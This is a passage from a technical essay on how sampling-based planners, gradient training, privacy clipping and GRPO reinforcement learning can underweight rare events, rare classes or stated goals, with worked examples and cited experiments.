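The chance of seeing no loss is 0.999^500, or 61%, and in all of those cases the planner chooses the action. The estimate is still unbiased, because the probability-weighted average of the third column is exactly −1. Most runs give an estimate that is somewhat too high, and the rest give one that is too low by a larger amount on average. These errors cancel when averaged, but not in the decisions, which depend only on whether the estimate is above or below zero. The planner rejects the action whether the estimate is −7 or −1, so the estimates that are too low don't make up for the ones that are too high.

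The loss has no weight in 61% of runs and at least double its stated weight in the others. Raising the penalty from 2,000 to 20,000 would not help in the 61%, because the loss never occurs in those simulations. The share of wrong decisions falls to 37% with 1,000 simulations and about 3% with 10,000. More options make things worse, because the planner picks whichever looks best. With three actions that carry this risk, the chance that at least one looks safe after 500 simulations each is 94%. Limited sampling also makes planners pass up rare large gains.

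### Monte Carlo tree search and traps

Many planners don't divide their simulations evenly but concentrate them on actions that have done well so far. The best-known method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps, as Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, describe:

1. *Selection*: starting from the current situation, follow promising actions through the tree until reaching its edge.
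2. *Expansion*: add a new situation to the tree there.
3. *Evaluation*: simulate onward from the new situation with a simple rule, such as random moves, and record the result.
4. *Backup*: use the result to update the averages of every situation along the path.

In a common version called UCT, the selection step picks the action i with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

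where X̄_i is the action's average result so far, n_i is how often the search has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. The second part favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

Disasters make c hard to choose. Kim and colleagues tested the formula on two options that usually cost about 30 and 70, each with a 10% chance of costing 1,000 instead. With c = 50, which worked well for the same options without disasters, the method chose the lower-cost option only about 60% of the time. The search sampled plenty of disasters, but their high costs obscured the difference in ordinary costs, which was the only difference between the options.

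In games, a planner that averages over the opponent's replies can miss the one reply that beats it. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied *traps* in chess, which are moves that let the opponent force a win soon afterwards. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 30 possible replies, one of which wins, while the rest lead to an even game. If a certain loss is −1 and an even game is 0, the plain average over the replies is about −0.03, but against a competent opponent the move is worth −1. UCT, a sampling-based search algorithm, gradually shifts its simulations toward the opponent's best replies, so its estimates eventually reach the right value, but this can take very long if the win requires several precise moves.

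Ramanujan and colleagues found traps of this kind in roughly 12% of positions reached after 47 moves by either side in grandmaster games. They then gave UCT as much search effort as *minimax*, the traditional method, which checks every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes that both sides play their best moves. A minimax search one move deeper than the trap's level always finds it. UCT's estimates for four example positions were:

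| Trap level | Move UCT rated best | Trap move | True value of the trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

UCT ranked the trap below its top-ranked move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was at most 0.01. The researchers then started the search inside the trap, with up to ten times the effort that minimax needed. The estimate for the level-3 trap fell quickly to −1, while those for levels 5 and 7 generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 case, UCT searched deep enough to find the loss but searched the wrong positions, spending nearly 95% of its time on those more than seven moves ahead.

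These results apply to a plain version of UCT that judges positions by simulated play alone. A later paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), found that adding a function to evaluate positions makes UCT much stronger. *On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax* (2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search as a powerful alternative to minimax, particularly since its use in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game programs that evaluate positions with neural networks. Ramanujan and colleagues also expected few traps in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the game. The danger is greatest where one small part of the situation, like the king in chess, can decide the outcome.

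### Simulating dangers on purpose

*Importance sampling* makes a planner simulate dangerous events more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If an event s has true probability p(s) and the planner simulates it with probability q(s), it multiplies the result f(s) by p(s)/q(s). The estimate from n simulations is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i)\,\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)} .$$

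In the example with the loss of 2,000, the planner could simulate the loss in half of its runs. A run with the loss then counts as −1,999 × 0.002, or about −4, and a run without it as 1 × 1.998, or about +2. The average is still −1, but the results vary by only a few points instead of 2,000. With 20 of these simulations, the planner would wrongly take the action about 6% of the time, compared with 61% for 500 ordinary simulations.

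In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested this with a planner for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. In one task, the robot must open one of two doors. Opening the right-hand door earns a reward of 10 in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% there is a tiger behind it and the robot loses 10,000. The robot can first listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time.

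With importance sampling, the planner came close to the best possible result using 32 simulated scenarios, while ordinary sampling fell short even with 500. One reason is that after the planner listens once and gets a reassuring answer, the probability of a tiger behind the right-hand door is about 0.18%, so 500 scenarios contain no tiger 41% of the time. But opening the door at that point is still worth about −8 on average.

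| Task | Average result, ordinary sampling | Average result, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind a door | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| Avoiding an aircraft collision | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Clearing landmines | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| Collecting rocks, with no rare danger | 18.37 | 18.68 |

Importance sampling helped in the three tasks with rare dangers, and the robot set off fewer mines in the mine-clearing task. The difference in the rock-collecting task was within the margin of error.

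The method works only for dangers identified in advance. Luo and colleagues' program used 50,000 practice runs to learn which situations to simulate more often, based on features that the researchers chose by hand, such as the distance to the nearest mine. A danger that arises in one run in a million would be missing from 50,000 runs about 95% of the time, and the program would then have no examples of it to learn from. Kim and colleagues tried a related technique called *splitting*, which copies a simulation whenever it comes closer to a disaster and continues from each copy. Splitting also requires a definition of "closer".

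### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

A planner can do better by looking less far ahead. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris, where a line cleared later is worth as much as one cleared now, so the true discount factor is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game with that factor and just over 20,000 with a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, which is equivalent to looking six to eight steps ahead on average.

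The program relied on rough estimates of how good each position was. Petrik and Scherrer divide its shortfall into a loss from discounting and a loss from errors in these estimates. Lowering the discount factor increases the loss from discounting but reduces the loss from errors. In Tetris, a player clears a line only every 2.5 moves on average, while the estimates can be wrong at every move. They argue that discounting therefore removes more error than useful information.

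Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when a planner learns its model of the world from limited data. The further ahead it looks, the more different plans could appear best, and the greater the risk of choosing one that only suits accidents in the data. If γ = 0 and there are no ties, only one plan is possible, which is to take the highest immediate reward everywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ instead of the true factor γ₀ is at most

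$$\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,S A\, N_\gamma}{\delta}} .$$

Here R is the largest reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and n is the number of observations of each action in each situation. N_γ is the number of plans that could be optimal under some model of the world. The first part shrinks as γ approaches γ₀, while the second grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

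In tests on 1,000 small random problems with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose with the amount of data. Similarly, when UCT had an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations, an intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further by adjusting the horizon to how reliable the model is in each situation.

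These experiments measured total reward, so they don't show that a shorter horizon protects every term. The random problems had moderate rewards everywhere and no single large, late harm like the one in the maintenance example. A planner with a short horizon could get a better average result and still ignore such a harm completely. The argument for a short horizon no longer holds when the model is accurate and computation is plentiful. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) treats a short horizon, when the model is accurate, simply as a way to save computation at the risk of worse plans.

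### Which goals language models drop

People increasingly ask language models to plan trips, purchases and schedules from instructions in ordinary words. Some instructions are hard constraints, which a plan must meet to be valid, and others are *soft goals*, which only make a plan better. *U-Define* (2026) points out that a hard constraint given to a language model in words acts more like a soft goal, because nothing enforces it.

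*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning such requests into mathematics, shows what following stated priorities exactly would mean for travel plans. If V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of strong and weak preferences that a plan x violates, and f₀ is its cost, the best plan is

$$\underset{x}{\operatorname{lex\,min}}\;\bigl(V_1(x),\,V_2(x),\,f_0(x)\bigr).$$

The planner first makes V₁ as small as possible, then V₂ among the plans that remain, and only then the cost.

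Language models have strayed far from this kind of order. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by giving them a travel budget and then adding a preference the budget could not cover, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant "if possible". The right response was to drop the preference. GPT-4o exceeded the budget to meet the preference in 59% of cases, and Llama did so in 61.9%.

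The order of the instructions might explain this, since the preference came last. In a separate test without such conflicts, GPT-4o kept to the budget in 63% of plans when the budget came after the other requirements, but in only 47% when it came before them. Llama showed a similar pattern. Position made little difference for requirements that concern a single choice, such as the type of room. The budget may be more fragile because it depends on every choice in the plan, so any later change can break it. Oh and colleagues didn't test conflicts in which the preference came first, so their results can't separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

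Evidence from writing tasks suggests that models tend to miss the requirements that are hardest to meet. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements for a short text, in random order and without priorities. A requirement's type affected whether the models met it much more than its position in the list, which had almost no effect. As the list grew, success on structural requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs, declined twice as fast as success on requirements about words. Success declined most on requirements that a model has to keep track of throughout the text.

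Models met a lone requirement 72% of the time. Each added requirement cut the success rate for any one requirement to 92.2% of its previous level on average, so the rate was about 41% with eight. Failures were nearly independent, so meeting one requirement wasn't the main reason for failing another. Asking a model to plan before writing didn't help, and letting it correct itself or try five times raised the number of requirements it could manage by only one or two. These kinds of extra search therefore recover few of the requirements that models miss.

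A larger search can help more with finding the best of many options than with meeting hard constraints. In *COMPASS*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) had models book hotels, flights and park permits in 281 tasks, each with hard constraints and one stated preference, such as the lowest price. The leading models met all the constraints in 70% to 90% of tasks, but their plans ranked near the top for the stated preference in only 20% to 60%. A model can check a constraint by looking at one hotel, but it has to compare many to find the cheapest.

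Models that found more offers did better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write programs to search the database, the share of its plans in the best 10% rose from 57% to 66%. Without programs, it rarely made more than 30 different searches, and when it did, its results got worse. This suggests it also had trouble using what it found. Results also got worse when the simulated user revealed the constraints gradually.

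Planners don't always sacrifice soft goals before hard constraints. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), six models attempted 200 planning problems without a solver. The best model met all the constraints in only 65% of them, but the answers that did so averaged 89% to 96% of the optimum. The models had all the data from the start, so they didn't need to search for options. Pursuing soft goals also doesn't necessarily take effort away from meeting hard constraints. *WorldTravel* (2026) told GPT-5.2 to ignore prices and hotel choice and focus on a workable timetable. Its success rate on 150 text tasks rose from 32.67% to 33.33%, a difference of one task.

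Difficulty therefore explains the pattern best. Order seems to matter mainly when instructions arrive over several turns and a later instruction changes a total such as the budget. Stated priority had the least influence in the one direct test, but that test used two models from 2024, and newer models may respect priorities better.

One way to make stated priorities count is to leave the optimization to an exact solver instead of the language model. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) found that models were unreliable at optimizing preferences through their own reasoning but effective at translating them into code for such a solver. The solver applies whatever weights the code contains, so if the solution still neglects a goal, the objective was probably mistranslated.

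## When gradient training ignores the weights in its loss

Unlike an exact solver, the algorithms that train neural networks do not always produce a result that reflects the weights in their objective. A developer can make errors on one class count 256 times as much as errors on another and, after enough training, get much the same model as without the weights.

Training minimizes a *loss*, a number that grows with the model's errors. With weights, the objective is

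$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on training example i, and ω_i is that example's weight. *Gradient descent* works out the direction in which L rises fastest, called the gradient ∇L, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

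The learning rate η sets the step size. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) saves time by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Developers often use *importance weighting*, which means raising ω_i for rare classes or for kinds of example that will be more common in use than in the training data.

### How the weights fade

Suppose a model has only two training examples. One lies at −1, belongs to the class "no" and has a weight of 100. The other lies at +1, belongs to the class "yes" and has a weight of 1. The model gives each position x the score wx + b and answers "yes" if the score is positive, so the boundary between the answers is at −b/w. Under exponential loss, the total is

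$$L = 100\,e^{-(w-b)} + e^{-(w+b)}.$$

For any slope w, the best offset b makes the two parts equal, which gives b = −½ ln 100, or about −2.3. The boundary is then at 2.3/w, closer to the "yes" example, so the "no" example gets more room, as its weight requires.

But with this offset the loss is 20e^(−w), which keeps falling as w grows. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the slope, and the boundary drifts back toward the midpoint. If the steps are small, the slope reaches w after a training time of (e^w − 1)/20, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

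| Slope w | Boundary | Loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00000004 | 24 million |

Until the slope reaches 2.3, the weights make the model answer "no" for both examples. For any other weight ratio R, the boundary is at (ln R)/(2w), so as w grows it approaches the same midpoint.

The weights lose their influence once the model classifies both examples correctly, because scaling up its scores then shrinks both losses at once. This can bring the total loss as close to zero as we like for any boundary between the two examples. The objective therefore doesn't determine which boundary the model learns, just as it didn't decide between the tied answers in the school example, and the result depends on the training algorithm.

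For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which boundary the algorithm chooses. If some straight boundary separates the classes, the parameters after t steps are

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where θ̂ describes the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the growing first part eventually swamps it. In the two-point example, the offset of −2.3 is part of this remainder. The boundary approaches its limit only at the rate 1/log t, while the loss falls at the much faster rate 1/t. A loss close to zero therefore does not mean that the weights have already faded.

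Adding weights doesn't change the limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 100 is equivalent to including an example 100 times, and extra copies in the same place don't move the maximum-margin boundary. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show what the weights do change. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the direction of the parameters and its limit is at most

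$$\frac{\log n + D(p^*,\omega) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}.$$

Here γ* is the widest possible margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and D(p\*, ω) measures how far the weights ω are from p\*, which is concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Weights that emphasize those examples can speed up training, but the bound goes to zero as t grows for any weights.

The weights keep their effect if the examples conflict. Suppose the "yes" and "no" examples had the same position, like two loan applicants with identical records, only one of whom repaid. The model would have to give both the same score, and the best score would be −2.3 however long training continued. Xu and colleagues prove that weights still determine the part of the solution that depends on such inseparable data.

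### Importance weighting in deep networks

Large neural networks can fit almost any training set perfectly, so they rarely have to trade off one training example against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights lose their effect in these networks too. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog pictures, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each model for 1,000 passes through the data, or *epochs*, and repeated every setting with nine random starting points.

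Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a model labelled as dogs. By the end, the share no longer clearly depended on the weights, even though they differed by a factor of up to 65,536. The models also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points under a single weighting. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% figure uses a majority vote over the nine runs, which removes some random variation.

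Flipping the labels of 5% of the training images did not restore the weights' effect, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its answers took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore work well over the usual number of epochs and fail only when training continues for much longer.

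This also explains why stopping early helps. Another remedy is *L2 regularization*, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps the scores from growing without limit. In the two-point example, adding 0.001w² to the loss stops the boundary at 0.32, and adding 0.1w² stops it at 0.68. The stated weights are 100:1 in both cases, but their effect depends on a penalty unrelated to the two classes. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They made the same objection to L2 regularization, that nobody knows how much of it a given set of weights requires.

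When Byrd and Lipton trained a model on fewer images of dogs than of cats, it labelled more test images as cats. Raising the weight on dogs did not correct this, but removing examples did. Developers can discard examples from the larger class until the classes are equal, though this loses data. Wang and colleagues later found this simple method to be a strong competitor to more elaborate ones.

### Losses that keep the weights

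Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the usual losses, which fall exponentially as an example's score improves. Under exponential loss, a weight of 100 is worth a fixed advantage of 4.6 in the score, which becomes negligible once the scores are large. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, for example as 1/z, where z is the score in favour of the correct answer. In the two-point example, the total is then

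$$\frac{100}{w-b} + \frac{1}{w+b}.$$

For a given slope, the best offset is b = −9w/11, so the boundary stays at 9/11, or about 0.82, however steep the slope becomes. If gradient descent trains the slope and the offset together, the boundary settles at about 0.65, which is still far from the midpoint.

The experiments used 5,000 images of cats and 500 of dogs, and a small set of portraits in which one combination of hair colour and gender had only 33 examples. When training continued well past perfect training accuracy, the new weighted loss gave up to 9% higher accuracy on unseen images than the usual weighted loss. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and the new one still did as well or better.

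Even when the weights in a loss affect training, their effect may not match their sizes. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the standard correction is a weight of τ on the smaller class. In the theoretical setting that Wang and colleagues studied, their guarantee of low error requires a weight of about τ³. With a tenfold imbalance, that is a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

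Other researchers rescale each class's scores inside the loss, as in *vector-scaling* loss, instead of multiplying the loss itself. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes vector-scaling loss as a way to overcome the fading of weights in large models. After extensive tuning, training with it gave 2% higher accuracy on the cats and dogs than training with the loss from Wang and colleagues, though the margins of error overlapped.

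In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) confirm that weights do not change the final phase of training in very large networks, but report that they clearly help earlier. They trained a small network to recognize four handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by step 70.

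A simplified model explains why training separates common digits before rare ones. The time it needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the data, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. If common digits have ten times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns the distinction between common digits about 3.2 times sooner. Weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning times equal. The model reaches the same final solution with or without the weights.

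### How the update rule affects rare data

Without such weights, a model whose training stops early may have learned little about rare cases. This problem is extreme in language models, which predict one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, because a few tokens are far more common than the rest. A token's share of the text acts as its weight in the average loss. Each rare token has a tiny weight, but together the rare tokens make up much of the text.

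In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models, made progress on every group.

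A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose each token k has its own parameter, which starts at a distance of 1 from its best value, and its share of the data is π_k. If the loss is half the squared distance, gradient descent leaves a distance after t steps of

$$(1 - \eta\,\pi_k)^t.$$

With η = 1, a token that makes up half the data comes within 0.1% of its best value in 10 steps, while one that makes up 0.05% needs about 13,800 steps. A much larger learning rate would not help, because the common token's parameter would overshoot. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels π_k. In a simplified version called *sign descent*, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, so rare and common tokens improve equally fast.

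Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect with images. They started with a dataset of ten handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that each group made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam learned both groups. Gradient descent used the full dataset at every step, so its failure did not come from small batches missing the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight also improved SGD, because training was still far from the stage where the effect of the weights fades.

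A newer algorithm, *Muon*, goes further than Adam. Each layer of a network stores its parameters in a matrix, and the gradient for that matrix is a sum of separate patterns u_i v_i^⊤ with strengths s_i. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths equal:

$$\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

If the strengths mainly reflect how often facts occur in the data, Muon learns common and rare facts at about the same rate. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with a 160-million-parameter language model that had to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others in the training data. SGD, Adam and Muon all did well on the people who appeared most often. Adam did better than SGD on the rarest, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

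Muon's advantage over Adam came mostly from the parts of the network that store facts. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the parts that store facts gave a loss of 3.59, while using it only for the parts that decide which earlier words to attend to gave 3.89. In a simplified memory, Muon provably learns every fact almost equally well at each stage. Whether Adam does depends on how the network represents the facts.

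Learning weak patterns faster does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that SGD did better than Muon on tasks where the dominant patterns were the ones worth learning. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that the random noise from small batches can make Muon learn strong patterns first again.

Results for rare tokens also don't carry over directly to groups of people. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that the choice of optimizer affected accuracy gaps between groups more consistently than model size or batch size did. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, SGD tended to produce smaller gaps than Adam.

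### When more training helps

Longer training fixes slow learning but gradually reduces the effect of importance weights. In the simplified memory, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned fact grew at first, then shrank as the model learned everything. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, proved a similar result for a linear model with squared loss. Gradient descent and a simplified Muon reach the same solution, and rare classes do better under Muon only if training stops early.

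With the losses that classifiers normally use, different algorithms can also approach different decision boundaries. Vasudeva and colleagues observed that gradient descent, sign descent and the simplified Muon each approached the boundary with the widest margin under its own measure of distance. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that, for neural networks in general, the choice of algorithm affects what kind of solution a model learns as well as how quickly.

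A model may also classify every training example correctly and still do badly on new examples of a rare class. In the setting that Wang, Chatterji and colleagues studied, the maximum-margin boundary fits all the training data. But when those data are severely imbalanced, it misclassifies at least one in eight new examples from a population where the classes are equally common. The errors are mainly on the class that was rarer in training. More training with the usual loss only brings the model closer to that boundary.

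### Clipping gradients to protect privacy

Some training methods limit a group's influence at every step. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that no single person's data can change a model by more than a set amount. The usual method, *DP-SGD*, shortens ("clips") each example's gradient g to a maximum length S and then adds random noise to the total:

$$g \;\longrightarrow\; g\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{S}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

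An example whose gradient g is longer than S therefore counts for only S/‖g‖ of its stated weight. Examples the model handles badly have long gradients, and these examples often include members of small groups.

Raising such a group's weight before clipping has no effect, because the algorithm cuts the longer gradient back to the same length S. Normalizing a reward cancels a constant multiplier in the same way. Raising the weight after clipping would let one person's data move the model further than the privacy guarantee allows. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) note in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that developers therefore cannot directly combine reweighting with DP-SGD.

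To measure the effect, they trained a network on handwritten digits after reducing the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, it recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights to 93%. Together they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on twos fell only to 98%. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, so the noise could easily outweigh their clipped gradients. Training for longer did not reduce the gap and used up more of the privacy budget.

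Private training also reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones in a set of 500 darker-skinned and 29,500 lighter-skinned faces. Accuracy likewise fell more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in standard American English, which outnumbered them 60 to 1. Rare groups do not always lose much accuracy, however. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of wildlife photographs, but the private model still recognized them well.

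Clipping can bias a model even without noise. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of estimating the average of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1, so the correct answer is 0.4. If each value's gradient is clipped to a fixed limit S below 0.6, the zeros pull the estimate m down with force 0.6m, and the ones pull it up with force 0.4S. These forces balance at m = 2S/3, so a limit of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.2, however long training continues. This is the average the dataset would have if each 1 counted three eighths as much as each 0.

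*Adaptive* clipping can make this worse. It lowers the limit as gradients shrink during training, and the majority's gradients shrink first. In the example, the limit falls toward zero until every value has equal influence and the estimate becomes the majority value, 0. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues set a minimum for the limit. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy for the worst-served class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points over a fixed limit.

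A higher clipping limit also requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee, and that noise itself harms small groups. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that, at a given level of privacy, a lower limit could make the gap between groups appear later. Researchers have therefore tried changing how clipping works instead of only moving the limit. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) adjusts clipping separately for each group, and *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve.

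## Several rewards in the reinforcement learning of language models

Clipping changes how much individual examples count in training. Reinforcement learning often rescales in a similar way, which changes how much whole prompts count and sometimes how much one goal counts relative to another. A language model writes answers, receives numerical rewards for them and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Developers often use a weighted sum of several rewards, such as rewards for correctness, brevity and safety.

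### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. Many other developers have since adopted it. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores.
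3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the totals vary. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
5. It makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

If r_j is the weighted total for answer j, the advantage is

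$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Total reward | After subtracting the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Correct and long | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −0.75 | −1.34 |

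Being correct adds 1.79 to an answer's advantage and being short adds 0.89, so correctness still counts twice as much as brevity. Dividing all four totals by the same standard deviation cannot change this ratio. But it does change how much one prompt counts relative to another, because each prompt has its own standard deviation.

### Why some prompts count more than others

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the goal is the highest average success rate over all prompts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a prompt solved half the time and about 0.1 for one solved 1% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a small improvement on the harder prompt count about five times as much as the same improvement on the easier one. A prompt solved 99% of the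 time gets the same extra weight.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the result as a change of objective. With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the extra weight that each prompt receives.

The effect is much weaker in groups of ordinary size. The factor of five falls to about 3.4 with 64 answers per prompt and 1.4 with eight, according to Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. When the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer and provide no training signal. In a group with one right answer, the standard deviation is 0.33 instead of 0.1, so dividing by it enlarges the signal much less.

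*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also reports a modest effect, in a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts and groups of eight. The prompts' starting difficulties were taken from a real set of mathematics problems. With GRPO, 17.0% of the total update came from prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, compared with 14.3% for a version without the division.

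That version is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It follows the slope of the average success rate exactly. *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, because its objective multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by p(1 − p). By this measure, a prompt solved 1% of the time counts a twenty-fifth as much as one solved half the time, compared with a fifth under GRPO. Dr. GRPO nevertheless keeps to the stated weights. A success rate close to 0 or 1 responds less to a change in the model, so even the exact slope gives such prompts small updates.

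GRPO and Dr. GRPO have the same optimum if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly, so the reweighting then affects only the order in which it learns them. When the model is too small for that, improving its accuracy on some prompts lowers it on others, and GRPO can produce a different tradeoff from Dr. GRPO however long training continues.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation also has a practical benefit. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it works like an adjustable step size, with larger steps on prompts where the objective curves gently. In their theoretical model, where prompts do not interfere with each other, GRPO has a better guarantee than the same method without the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The division improved results for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the results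 with and without it were not statistically distinguishable.

### A preference for long wrong answers

GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, short ones get a stronger push per token. The optimizer thus adds a preference for long wrong answers that nobody put into the reward.

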